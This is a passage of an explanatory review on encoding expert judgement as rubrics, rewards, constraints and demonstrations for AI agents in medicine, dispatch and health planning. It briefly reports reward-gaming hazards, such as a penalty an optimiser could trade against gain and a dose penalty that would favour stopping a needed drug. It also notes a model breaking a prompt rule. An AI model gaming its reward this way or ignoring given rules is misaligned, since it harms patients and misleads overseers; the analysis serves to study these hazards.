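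In these experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. The weights hardly seemed to matter. Models trained on rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8% on a HealthBench subset, against 37.2% with the labels and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Without error margins, the 1.6-point difference between the first two could be noise. Removing the criteria that described errors to avoid also made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this was because the language models writing the rubrics were bad at anticipating serious mistakes. The result is no reason to think that the penalty in Call C is unimportant.

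### What medical examiners learned about checklists

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall ratings for decades, mostly in examinations where a candidate interviews an actor playing a patient while an examiner watches. *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales* (Regehr, MacRae and colleagues, 1998) found that experts' overall ratings were more consistent across test cases than checklist scores and better at distinguishing levels of training. Having the examiner also fill in a checklist did not improve the overall rating.

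That last result seems to conflict with the finding that graders do better with a rubric. The likely explanation is that experienced examiners already have criteria in mind, while a small language model needs to be given them. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped graders of every size choose the better of two medical answers, and helped the smaller ones most. If this explanation is right, written criteria should matter less as graders improve, at least when they cover knowledge the grader could have learned elsewhere.

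*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reports a more serious finding. Medical students, residents and practising family physicians each interviewed simulated patients, and the experienced physicians got the highest overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores. A plausible reason is that experts ask fewer questions because they recognise a pattern early and test it directly, while students work through the list. A checklist that gives a point for every question asked rewards the students' method. An experienced dispatcher who sends the ambulance after hearing "sudden", "tearing" and "eighty" could lose points in the same way.

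*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) later weakened the case against checklists. It covered 45 studies of simulation-based assessment and found that raters agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or overall ratings. Checklists were also better at telling trainees apart than earlier work had suggested, although overall ratings were more consistent across test cases and may capture expertise better. Many of the studies concerned surgery and other procedures, where skipping a step is more clearly a fault than in an interview.

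Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark in which rubric scores were only weakly related to the quality of the work, with a rank correlation of 0.150 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Comparing two pieces of work directly and choosing the better one gave a correlation of 0.908. This is one benchmark in one profession, so it isn't conclusive, but it shows that precise criteria can miss what makes work good.

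### Scoring a whole encounter

HealthBench's criteria apply to one reply. An agent that interviews a patient for 20 turns and then decides what to do needs a rubric for the whole encounter. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, built one at Google to train Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated telehealth consultations. The rubric has 26 items, most of them on a scale from 1 to 5, in six groups:

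| Group | Share of the main score |
|---|---|
| Management: urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up | 3/9 |
| Diagnosis | 2/9 |
| History-taking | 1/9 |
| Communication | 1/9 |
| Documentation | 1/9 |
| Conversational style | 1/9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, grades each topic in a separate request that includes only the relevant material. For example, it doesn't have to judge empathy in the same request as the clinical note. Liévin and colleagues justify the split by citing research in which separate criteria made human graders more consistent. That is a reasonable argument about consistency, but graders can also agree perfectly when using a checklist that gives the best clinicians low scores.

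The main score runs from 0 to 3, and safety flags subtract from it. Inventing clinical information subtracts 2 points, and a contraindicated action, such as prescribing opioids to a patient with a concealed addiction, subtracts 3. In scenarios designed to test safety, setting too low an urgency or missing a red flag also subtracts 3. Under these rules, good manners could never lift Call C above Call D, because a 3-point deduction reduces even a perfect main score to 0. The total penalty is capped at 3, so after one such error a second doesn't lower the score further. The urgency flag also applies only in the safety scenarios, which made up 2% of the training mix. In the other scenarios, urgency was one of six items under management.

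Training reduced the share of safety scenarios in which the agent missed a red flag from 45.5% to 31.5%, and the share in which it missed a critical question from 65.5% to 43.5%. The share in which it rated urgency too low did not improve (4.0% before, 4.5% after), but had little room to fall. These figures come from the same grading system that supplied the reward. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that this system is biased towards the trained model, and they rely more on outside tests. Clinicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of 97 blinded comparisons. On two sets of cases from an independent benchmark, its diagnoses were right 4.2 and 6.5 percentage points more often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

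The agent's biggest advantage with the clinicians was in gathering information, where they preferred it in 90.7% of cases. Checklists also reward thoroughness most readily. Liévin and colleagues had to penalize conversations starting at 30 turns because the agent otherwise worked through long lists of symptoms instead of testing a hypothesis, much like the students in the Hodges study. Cancer specialists who reviewed the trained agent noticed that it often asked several questions in one turn, which could overwhelm a patient. Penalizing the number of turns does not discourage this and may encourage it.

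### Criteria written with hindsight

ResidencyRL's grader can check a diagnosis because the researchers invented the patient. For real patients, the closest substitute for a known answer is the record of what happened next. Nagar and colleagues used such records to build rubrics from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records. They cut each patient's record at a random point, usually near the middle. A language model with access to the whole record wrote a question about the next decision, a reference answer and a rubric. The model in training saw only the part before the cut.

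Knowing how a case ended can bias the choice of rubric criteria. If the author of a rubric for the emergency call knows that the man's aorta ruptured, "Asks about a history of aneurysm" looks essential. The author might have left that criterion out had the same words come from a caller whose husband turned out to be constipated. An agent can't tell the two calls apart when it has to decide, so its grade would depend on luck.

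As a partial safeguard, Nagar and colleagues require that the question be answerable from the earlier record alone and that at least one later event support the reference answer. But the model that writes the criteria has access to the later events too, and a treatment isn't wrong just because the doctors chose a different one.

They also left out every patient who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the rubrics would not present harmful care as good practice. This is sensible, but it can still let in poor decisions, because some patients recover despite them. It also removes the cases most useful for learning about serious mistakes. A dispatch centre that applied the same rule to ruptured aneurysms would discard most cases, because most of those patients die.

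The resulting eight-billion-parameter model scored 84.91% on the researchers' own test, compared with 77.83% for GPT-5. Rubric training raised the original model's score only from 75.28% to 77.95%. Most of the gain, about seven points, came from merging the trained model's weights with those of the original.

In blind comparisons, physicians' preferences differed by specialty. Two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the trained model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of cases, whereas two family physicians preferred it in 48.0%. The trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. The surgeons valued exhaustive lists, but the family physicians wanted the answer first and thought ordering every possible test was unwise when resources were short. Nagar and colleagues attribute the length to the rubric, which rewards listing clinical steps.

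### Who should write the criteria

Expert time is expensive, and most of the rubrics in these training experiments came from language models. Gunjal and colleagues tested how much this hurts performance by training the same small model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions with different sources of reward, then testing each version on 1,000 other questions.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
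|---|---|
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Overall rating alone | 23.9% |

Model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own, even though physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test, but only when the model could see a good answer to the question. Expert judgement still entered the process through that answer. This could save a lot of money, because writing one good answer is probably quicker than writing and weighting ten criteria. The method suits a medical question better than an emergency call, because a recording of one good call shows what the dispatcher asked, but not which questions were optional or which mistakes she was careful to avoid.

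Other comparisons favour rubrics written by humans. Chen and colleagues cite RubricBench, which used 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs of answers and found that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones made graders 27% more accurate on average. The models tended to write criteria about format and length and to overlook unstated requirements, such as whether a plan was feasible or safe. The survey also cites an experiment in which hastily generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing between answers from 55.6% to 42.9%, so a bad rubric can be worse than none. These results are compatible with those of Gunjal and colleagues, who did not select their training questions for difficulty and whose best model-written rubrics drew on a reference answer. The difficult cases are the important ones for dispatch, since most callers with abdominal pain will be fine whatever the agent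 does.

A common compromise is to have a model draft the criteria and an expert correct them. Nagar and colleagues had their four physicians do this for 230 cases, and the physicians judged 89.1% of the criteria suitable. The surgeons accepted 83.1% and the family physicians 94.0%. All four mostly deleted or reordered criteria, and their additions came to just 1.2%. The drafts may have been nearly complete, but the physicians may also have missed gaps, because an expert given a plausible list has little reason to look for what is missing. The surgeons who taught the airway procedure left out much of what they knew until an interviewer prompted them.

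## Turning planners' and dispatchers' advice into rewards and constraints

A rubric scores an agent's work after it is done, but planners and dispatchers often give advice about the decision itself, such as "every zone should get at least three health facilities". Engineers can build this advice into a system in three ways. They can write it as a reward that gives a plan points for each zone with at least three facilities. They can write it as a constraint that rules out any plan leaving a zone with fewer. Or they can put it in a language model's prompt as an instruction, which the model may not follow.

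### Siting health facilities in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading rural health posts to offer services such as childbirth care, but it can't afford to upgrade them all. An algorithm can work out which sites would bring the most people within a two-hour walk of a facility, but expert judgement and negotiation settle most of the choices, according to *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). Planners know about terrain and local politics, and they express this knowledge in sentences that are hard to turn into a formula.

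Their system, built with the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute, divides the work between an optimiser and a language model. The optimiser first picks sites without using the advice. It splits the region into small squares and repeatedly chooses the one that adds the most people not yet covered. The language model then receives the number of facilities in each district, some population figures and the advice, and moves one or two facilities between districts. The optimiser finds the best squares within the new district totals. The model comments on what changed, the comments go into its next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

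Two settings, α and β, limit how much coverage the plan can lose by following the advice. On a protected share α of the picks, the optimiser follows the advice only if the best square in an advised district adds at least β times as many people as the best square anywhere. In the paper's example, the advice puts all three facilities in district 1, one pick is protected and β is 0.5. The best square in district 1 adds 4 units of coverage, and the best in district 2 adds 10. Since 4 is less than half of 10, the optimiser overrides the advice on the protected pick and chooses the square in district 2. It follows the advice on the other two picks, which add 4 and 3, although district 2 still has a square that would add 8.

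Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the final plan *S* always covers at least a certain fraction of the people that the best possible plan of the same size would cover:

$$f(S) \ge (1 - e^{-\alpha\beta})\, f(\mathrm{OPT})$$

With α and β both at 1, the guaranteed fraction is 63%. With β at 1, it drops to 39% when α is 0.5, 22% when α is 0.25, and zero when α is 0. These are worst cases, and a real plan will usually do better. But the study's main comparison set α to 0, so its finding that every plan met the guarantee is uninformative, because any plan meets a guarantee of zero.

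Trabelsi and colleagues ran experiments on three regions, Afar, Somali and Benishangul-Gumuz. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than planners, to write the advice, which consisted of 20 sentences from four imaginary experts who contradict one another. The same model then wrote the code that scored how well a plan followed the advice.

As plans followed the advice more closely, coverage fell in all three regions. Giving the model written comments produced closer agreement with the advice than giving it only the numerical changes, but slightly lower coverage. Raising α generally restored coverage and weakened the agreement. The paper defends the lost coverage by arguing that an expert may rightly favour districts where people are in poor health. That would be a good reason if an expert had given the advice, but none did. The experiment shows that the method can steer a plan towards written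 advice, but not whether planners would prefer the result.

The paper's appendix shows how an instruction differs from a constraint. The language model's prompt includes a rule, marked as critical, that no district may receive fewer facilities than a stated minimum. The model seldom broke the rule when the minimums were small but broke it more often as they rose, so the researchers had the program prompt it again when necessary. The coverage guarantee doesn't have this problem, because the optimiser enforces it in code.

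### A reward function written from a sentence

Trabelsi and colleagues avoid turning each piece of advice into a numerical reward, which they consider laborious. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a language model for this in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*. Their setting is ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone women who seem likely to stop listening, but there are far more women than workers. A "restless bandit" is a mathematical model of this kind of problem, in which a planner divides a scarce resource among many people whose situations keep changing whether or not they receive it.

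ARMMAN's existing reward counts every engaged mother equally. With the DLM, an official can instead type a goal, such as giving priority to older mothers. The language model receives the goal and a list of recorded features, such as age and education, and writes a reward function in code. A training algorithm finds the best calling policy for that reward in a simulation. The model then uses a breakdown of the engaged mothers by group to pick the candidate reward that best fits the goal, and this reward serves as an example for the next round.

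The researchers tested this with 16 goals, each paired with a formula that the language model never saw. They scored each policy by that formula, with 0 for calling women at random and 1 for a policy trained on the formula. The DLM averaged 0.93, or 0.87 without the revision step, and the existing reward averaged 0.57. The goals prioritise particular groups, so the existing reward, which favours no group, was bound to do badly. The simulation drew on data from 7,668 mothers, but no health worker has used the system to choose whom to call.

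A reward can fit its goal loosely and still count as a reasonable attempt, as in the example of favouring older mothers. The table gives the reward for one engaged mother under each version.

| Version | Oldest group | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' formula | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Model's first attempt | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| After revision | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The model found the right feature, but its weights express only a mild preference, while the researchers intended an overwhelming one. In this example, revision made the mismatch worse. The policy also depends on which women respond to a call, which may be why rough weights often work well enough. An official who read the code could at least spot the mismatch.

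The model handled vague goals less well. The researchers used "technically challenged" to describe mothers who relied on a husband's or family member's phone. The model's first attempt also included women who were illiterate or took calls in the evening, and its revision kept only some of those with a husband's phone. Feedback about who benefited can't correct this kind of error because it doesn't show whom the official had in mind. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) argues that such systems need a traceable path from a stakeholder's words to the reward term and then to the resulting behaviour.

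Giving a favoured group more calls leaves fewer for everyone else, and the DLM has no equivalent of the Ethiopian coverage floor. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) adds a selection step outside the language model, which chooses among reward functions using a formula for overall welfare that the user picks. The paper reports more balanced results than language models achieved alone. The user still has to decide how to weigh one community's goals against another's.

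### Rules for each turn of an emergency call

DispatchMAS, the simulation in which language models play both caller and dispatcher, supplies expert knowledge through the dispatcher's prompt and has no reward. Li and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 32 chief complaints from US dispatch-training material, with typical symptoms, standard instructions and special considerations for each. At every turn, a small classifier assigns the conversation so far to one of the complaints or to "Lack of Information". The program then adds the guidance for that complaint to the dispatcher's prompt. A six-phase protocol sets the order of the call, from taking the address to closing.

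The caller model draws on the same body of facts. That should stop the two from inventing incompatible medical details, but it may also make the simulated patient more like a textbook case than a real patient would be.

The four physicians who rated the 100 calls judged that the dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of calls, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97% and gave advice in 91%. They rated the number of questions lower, giving it a middling score in 37% of calls. None of the seven items on their form covered whether the call received the right priority, the most important decision in the case of the eighty-year-old man.

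A protocol like this specifies what to ask once the dispatcher knows what kind of call it is. She still has to decide which complaint the caller's words describe, whether a vague answer is good enough, and when to stop asking. If a caller says her husband has back pain and has just fainted, the classifier might choose fainting, and an agent that followed the protocol exactly would then work through the wrong guidance. When Li and colleagues examined failed calls, they found both "premature misclassification" and "question overload".

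The physicians also differed significantly on whether the questions were relevant and whether the dispatcher contacted the right services, but not on whether the advice was helpful. One physician's consistently low marks explain much of the disagreement about relevance, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern. No professional dispatchers took part, and they would be better able than physicians to notice when an experienced colleague would have left the script.

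### Rewarding recovery and charging for treatment

Doctors in intensive care have to stabilise a patient without relying on stale test results or giving more treatment than necessary. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had language models turn those three aims into reward functions for sepsis treatment, ventilator settings and dialysis. The policies themselves are small neural networks trained on old hospital records, so the language model writes the objective and makes no treatment decisions. The reward for each hour has the form

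$$R = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) - \lambda C(a_t)$$

The potential, Φ, scores the patient's condition from 0 to 1. The first two terms compare the condition an hour later with the condition now, so they reward improvement. If the reward were based on the condition itself, a policy could accumulate reward indefinitely by keeping a patient stable but no better. The discount γ is 0.99, and the last term penalizes the treatment given, with weight λ.

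The language model chooses which measurements go into the potential, and clinicians check its choices. The model then writes a scoring curve for each measurement. Older readings count for less. In the paper's sample function for sepsis, a six-hour-old blood pressure reading has 37% of the weight of a fresh one. The model writes 20 candidate functions, and a program selects one that balances three tests: whether the function's total reward tracks survival, whether it avoids crediting decisions based on old data, and whether it favours improvement at low doses.

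In the sample function, each drug has five dose levels, from 0 to 4, and each step up lowers the reward by 0.0625 an hour. Suppose a patient's potential rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in an hour. The improvement adds 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.094 to the reward. The net reward is about 0.03 if the improvement took one step of one drug, and about −0.03 if it took two. Whether the improvement justifies the second step is a medical judgement, and here the answer depends on a constant that a language model wrote.

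The penalty also applies every hour, while keeping a patient steady brings almost no reward. Ten hours at the lowest dose add up to a penalty of about 0.6, while letting the patient slide from 0.6 to 0.1 loses at most 0.5. The sample function would therefore give a higher score for stopping the drug, even if the drug was all that kept the patient steady. The training method for the sepsis task partly protects against this because it keeps the policy close to what clinicians did.

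Xu and colleagues report that policies trained on established hand-written rewards tended to give higher doses than medR's policies, and they attribute this to the lack of a penalty for treatment. This is plausible because a drug that raises blood pressure improves the patient's readings immediately, even if it does harm later. However, the hand-written rewards differ from medR's in several other ways, and the researchers never tested medR's reward with only the penalty removed, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra dosing came from the missing penalty.

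They also tried using a language model as the reward. It read a patient's whole record, including whether the patient lived, and distributed +15 or −15 points among the steps it considered decisive. They report that knowing the outcome biased the model's assessment of the entire record, and that the model ignored the burden of treatment and the age of the data. Policies trained on these scores matched clinicians' dialysis doses for surviving patients 50.6% of the time, compared with 66.4% for medR.

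Most of that gap probably comes from the models used. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, produced the lower figure, while GPT-4 wrote the reward functions behind the higher one. When GPT-OSS-20B also wrote medR's functions, medR scored 53.8%. Results for both methods varied by more than ten points between runs. The objection about hindsight still applies, as it does to rubrics written from a patient's full record.

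The paper's main estimates put medR's policies well ahead of the clinicians' own decisions. But they measure success with a reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and nobody has treated a patient with these policies.

### When a rule should not have a price

A penalty for treatment works because doctors weigh treatment against its benefit, but they don't weigh a known severe allergy in the same way. Zhao argues that engineers should not represent such exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can accept the penalty in return for a larger gain, much as Call C outscored Call D despite C's dangerous error. If breaking a rule brings a gain *B* and incurs a penalty *P* with probability *p*, breaking it raises the expected reward whenever *B* > *pP*. With a penalty of 100 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of incurring it, any gain above 1 is enough.

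Raising the penalty makes such trades rarer but can spoil the rest of the training. Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts at an emergency call. One breaks the rule and scores −1,000, and the others score between 0 and 1. The average is about −125, so the other seven are all roughly 125 points above it. The algorithm therefore reinforces a mediocre attempt almost exactly as strongly as an excellent one.

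One alternative is to limit the average rate of violations, for example to one per thousand calls. Zhao warns that this may be too weak when a rare violation does severe harm. A policy could stay within the limit while making all its mistakes with the same kind of caller. Xu and colleagues present their treatment charge as equivalent to a limit on total treatment, but this holds only for a fixed λ. With λ fixed, the limit is a constant in their derivation and doesn't affect which policy scores best. Nothing in the training enforces the limit, so the charge only discourages treatment.

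A stricter method removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The agent then cannot take them, however large the benefit, provided the program identifies them correctly. Zhao suggests that clinical systems may need such safeguards, along with clinicians with the authority to overrule the policy.

The usual objection to hard constraints is that they can leave the agent with no permitted action. The Ethiopian paper includes an unintended example. In a sample of the language model's comments, one piece of advice is to place at least three facilities in every zone, and a separate rule requires at least seven in one of them. In a region with six zones, meeting both would take 22 facilities, but the budget was 20. Treating both as constraints would rule out every plan, while treating them as scored advice would still let the system choose a plan that came close.

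Rules can conflict in the same way in emergency dispatch, with less time to resolve the conflict. One rule might require an advanced crew for every unconscious patient, and another might forbid sending the last advanced crew out of the district. With one advanced crew left and an unconscious patient across the boundary, every option breaks a rule, including waiting. The designers need to decide in advance which rule takes priority or which human takes over, and that order of priority is itself expert knowledge. An interviewer using the critical decision method could ask a dispatcher to recall a real shift when she was down to her last advanced crew and describe what she did.

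## Learning from what experts do

Rubrics, rewards and constraints all require someone to state what matters. An agent can also learn this from experts' decisions, such as the priority a dispatcher gives each call, even when the experts can't explain how they decide.

The simplest way to learn from an expert's actions is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy what the expert did in each situation. Engineers train a language model on recorded calls to predict the dispatcher's next question or decision from the conversation so far. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer what the expert was aiming for. An algorithm searches for a reward that would make the recorded actions the best ones available, and engineers then train an agent on that reward. A well-inferred reward could guide the agent in situations the expert never faced, for which behaviour cloning has no examples.

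Many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. Suppose a dispatcher sends an advanced crew when she puts the chance of a life-threatening emergency at 10%, but a basic crew when she puts it at 1%. Let the harm from tying up an advanced crew be 1 and the harm from sending a basic crew to a real emergency be *V*. If the probability of an emergency is *p*, she should send the advanced crew whenever *pV* > 1. Her first choice implies that *V* is above 10 and her second that it is below 100, so any value in between fits both. But which crew she should send to a call with a 3% chance depends on the exact value. If *V* is 20, the expected harm from sending a basic crew is 0.6, so she should send one. If *V* is 50, it is 1.5, so she should send the advanced crew.

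More calls would narrow the range, but the calculation also needs the dispatcher's estimates of the risk, which call records rarely contain. A dispatcher who overestimates the risk can make the same choices as one who is especially concerned about missing emergencies, or one who mainly wants to avoid complaints. A reward of zero for everything fits any record, because it makes every action equally good. The algorithm therefore needs further assumptions to choose between rewards.

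### Nurses on a labour ward

*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) learns directly from experts' decisions, partly because inferring a reward for a large scheduling problem takes too much computation. The researchers worked with a Boston hospital where a "resource nurse" assigns each patient on the labour ward a room and a nurse. Seven resource nurses played a simulation of the ward for a total of two and a half hours, making more than 3,000 decisions.

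Each decision shows only that the nurse preferred one option to those she passed over, so a choice among five options gives four comparisons. The program describes each option by features, such as how busy a nurse is, and learns to predict which of two options the nurse would prefer. For a new patient, it compares every pair of options and recommends the one with the strongest overall result. A second model predicts whether the nurse would act now or wait.

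Fifteen other nurses then played the simulation with the program's advice. They accepted 114 of the 129 recommendations that the program ranked best and rejected 112 of the 127 that it ranked worst. These were fairly easy to tell apart, because some of the bad advice was impossible to carry out. The test shows that the program could separate good options from bad ones, but not that it could choose well between two reasonable ones.

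The scheduling method described in MIT News' *Robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor* still needs experts to name the features, although Gombolay says in the article that a robot can learn to schedule "just by watching humans doing the different tasks". The paper cites earlier research in which experts were good at naming what they considered but much worse at explaining how they reasoned about it. It therefore makes sense to ask experts for the features and learn the weights from their decisions, provided somebody mentions every important feature. Here, nobody had told the researchers that one room had cardiac monitoring equipment, so the program sometimes recommended a less suitable room for patients with heart conditions.

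The method still reached about 90% accuracy from 15 schedules when an artificial expert chose at random 20% of the time. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but a bad habit shared by all the nurses would not. Experts can also use different strategies, so a model trained on their pooled decisions may blend approaches that only work separately. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Paleja, Silva and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by having the model infer each demonstrator's strategy.

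### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert's behaviour was close to the best possible. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, argue that clinical practice often violates this assumption. They instead learned the objective from clinicians' accounts of how each case went. Their data came from 25,370 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and included the summary doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies.

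A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. Patients who died scored 1 or 2, and survivors scored 3 to 5 depending on how well they recovered. The researchers wrote a detailed description of each score, so the method still depends on written criteria. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores matched theirs about as closely as the clinicians' scores matched each other.

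Tan and colleagues then paired patients with different scores and trained a small neural network to give the better course a higher total reward. If *R* is a patient's total over all time steps, the network's probability that patient A's course was better than patient B's is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training puts more weight on pairs with very different scores and on summaries that describe the sepsis treatment clearly.

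The researchers trained one treatment policy on this reward and three on conventional rewards, using the same algorithm. Every four hours, each policy recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). To compare the policies, the researchers measured how far each patient's actual treatment was from each policy's recommendations and estimated how outcomes changed with that distance, adjusting for factors such as age and initial severity. If a policy is good, patients whose treatment was further from its recommendations should have worse outcomes. The table shows the change in outcomes associated with treatment one standard deviation further from each policy.

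| Reward used to train the policy | Odds of dying in hospital | Days without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.79 |
| Survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.12 |
| Organ failure, lactate and survival | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.35 |
| Early-warning score and survival | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.46 |
| None (random recommendations) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.17 |

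Agreement with the policy learned from summaries had the strongest association with recovery. Its association with survival was about the same as for two of the older rewards. The pattern was similar among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

These results don't show that patients would do better under the policy. Patients who deteriorate get more drugs and recover more slowly, so heavy treatment may be a sign of severe illness rather than a cause of poor outcomes. The researchers adjusted for the patient's condition at the start, but not for everything that happened afterwards.

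The two recovery measures also depend on the treatment. A day on vasopressors can't count as a day without organ support, and the study counts shock as unresolved while the patient is on them. If a policy recommends low doses, a patient who gets more than it recommends will tend to score worse on both measures even if the drugs do no harm.

The random policy suggests that this is a real problem. Shock ended about four hours sooner when treatment was further from the policy's recommendations, a statistically significant difference, even though random recommendations have no medical value. This is probably because random doses are middling on average, so the patients whose treatment differed most from them were mostly those who needed little. Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, which seems to understate the problem, but they acknowledge that their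 analysis can't establish cause and effect.

### What the records leave out

Statisticians call this problem confounding. Something influences both the expert's decision and the outcome, and the analysis fails to account for it. For example, a doctor might start a drug early because a patient looks grey. If the chart records the drug but not the patient's colour, the drug can look harmful because the patients who got it were sicker.

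Missing information can also mislead an agent that only copies experts' decisions. If the last advanced crew is out, a dispatcher may have to send a basic crew to an eighty-year-old with sudden pain. Unless the record includes which crews were free, the agent will learn that a basic crew is the right choice for such calls. It will also copy decisions that a centre makes out of habit, because the record looks the same whether or not the dispatcher thought about them. If the dispatcher reacted to fear in the caller's voice, a transcript includes her decision but not the reason for it.

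In intensive care, falling doses can mean that a patient is recovering, or that the family and doctors have decided to stop life-prolonging treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) identifies this "palliative confounder" in ICU records and reports that a standard measure of prediction error fails to detect the harmful imitation it causes.

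Collecting more records doesn't help if they all omit the same thing. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which uses a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, warns that confounding can be built into the reward itself. It also found that models' own estimates of how well their policies would do were 5 to 131 times too high.

One common remedy gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. When the policy differs a lot from clinicians' practice, very few patients get much weight. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested two language-model policies on 500 patients. Each had an effective sample size of about two patients, with a single patient carrying more than 60% of the total weight. Reweighting also can't correct for anything missing from the chart, so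 a prospective trial is needed to show that a policy helps patients.

### Criteria recovered from comments

Experts also reveal their standards when they review other people's work. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) tries to recover those standards from reviewers' comments on particular passages. A language model drafts a rubric from the comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer wrote about each marked passage. A grader compares each prediction with the real comment, and the model revises the rubric to reduce the mismatches. The process repeats for ten rounds.

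To check the recovered rubrics against known answers, the researchers had a language model write comments based on existing expert rubrics in six fields, including chemistry and health. Another model then scored each recovered rubric from 0 to 10 on recall, meaning how much of the original it covered, and precision, meaning how well it avoided inappropriate criteria. Refinement raised average recall from 8.07 to 9.24 but lowered precision from 7.99 to 7.80. These scores are good, but they show only that the method can recover criteria somebody had already written down, and tacit criteria are presumably harder to recover.

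With comments from human reviewers, the researchers could test only how well the rubric predicted new comments. For student essays, the score rose from 7.98 out of 10 without a rubric to 8.71 with the refined one. For research proposals, it rose from 3.00 to 3.42, which is within the variation between runs. That test covered only three proposals and one reviewer. The model was also given the passages the reviewer had commented on, so the test did not measure the ability to notice what needs attention, which is a large part of the skill on an emergency call.

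### What corrections add

A finished demonstration shows one acceptable way to handle a case, but not which steps mattered or how to recover from a mistake the expert would never make. The lack of recovery examples can cause trouble for an agent trained to copy the expert, because if it asks one odd question, the call can go in a direction that no recorded call went.

Corrections can fill some of these gaps. Suppose the agent gives the eighty-year-old man low priority and a reviewer writes, "Ask about an aneurysm before you decide." The comment identifies the step that went wrong and what the agent should have done instead, in a situation the agent created. Gombolay and colleagues describe an earlier system, for tasks such as driving, that requested more demonstrations when it was uncertain. This uses experts' time well, but it can't catch mistakes the agent makes confidently. A step without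 a comment is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have approved of it or missed a problem.

Demonstrations and corrections are both likely to include few rare emergencies. In the Los Angeles study of abdominal pain, seven of 33,267 calls were emergencies. At that rate, 1,000 randomly chosen recordings have an 81% chance of including none, and so do 1,000 of the agent's own calls corrected by a reviewer. Reinforcement learning may not make up for the missing cases later, as Murphy and Saenz found when they removed high-risk patients from the demonstrations. A dispatch centre would have to search its archives for these calls or stage them.

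### Choosing between demonstrations and rubrics

Published research on professional work seems to lack the most direct test, which would train one agent on experts' demonstrations and another on the same experts' rubric. The closest evidence comes from Yoshida and colleagues, who also tried giving the model the three most similar past comments in place of a rubric. The refined rubric predicted new comments better on all nine tasks, with an average score of 4.93 against 3.97. But it led by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on the two tasks with human comments, compared with an average of about 1.1 points on the other seven, where the comments came from rubrics. The experiment also put the past comments in a prompt rather than training a model on them.

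Other results favour learning from examples. Guidance inferred from tutors' conversations helped novices more than the experts' own account did. Spangher and colleagues' model predicted votes on stories much better when it learned from the texts as well as the written criteria.

Demonstrations seem most useful when experts can name the relevant cues but can't explain how they weigh them, the record contains those cues, and similar decisions come up often. Assigning rooms on a labour ward meets these conditions fairly well. Recognising a ruptured aneurysm over the telephone does not meet them, because the cases are rare and the transcript may omit the caller's tone. A rubric can at least include a criterion for an emergency that appears in none of the recordings.

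Gombolay and colleagues also combined demonstrations with explicit rules in a simulated task of defending a ship against missiles. A model trained on experts' games proposes a plan one action at a time, and a program checks each action against hard constraints. An optimiser then improves the plan according to a stated objective. Starting from the model's plan, the optimiser found the best plan 4.6 times faster on average than it did alone, and 9.5 times faster on problems with twice as many missiles as in the demonstrations.

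An emergency service has no formula for the best call, but it could divide the work in a similar way. Engineers could first train the agent on recorded calls, so it asks sensible questions often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them. They could then use a rubric to reward good handling of staged emergencies of kinds the recordings barely cover.

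## When experts disagree about an agent's decisions

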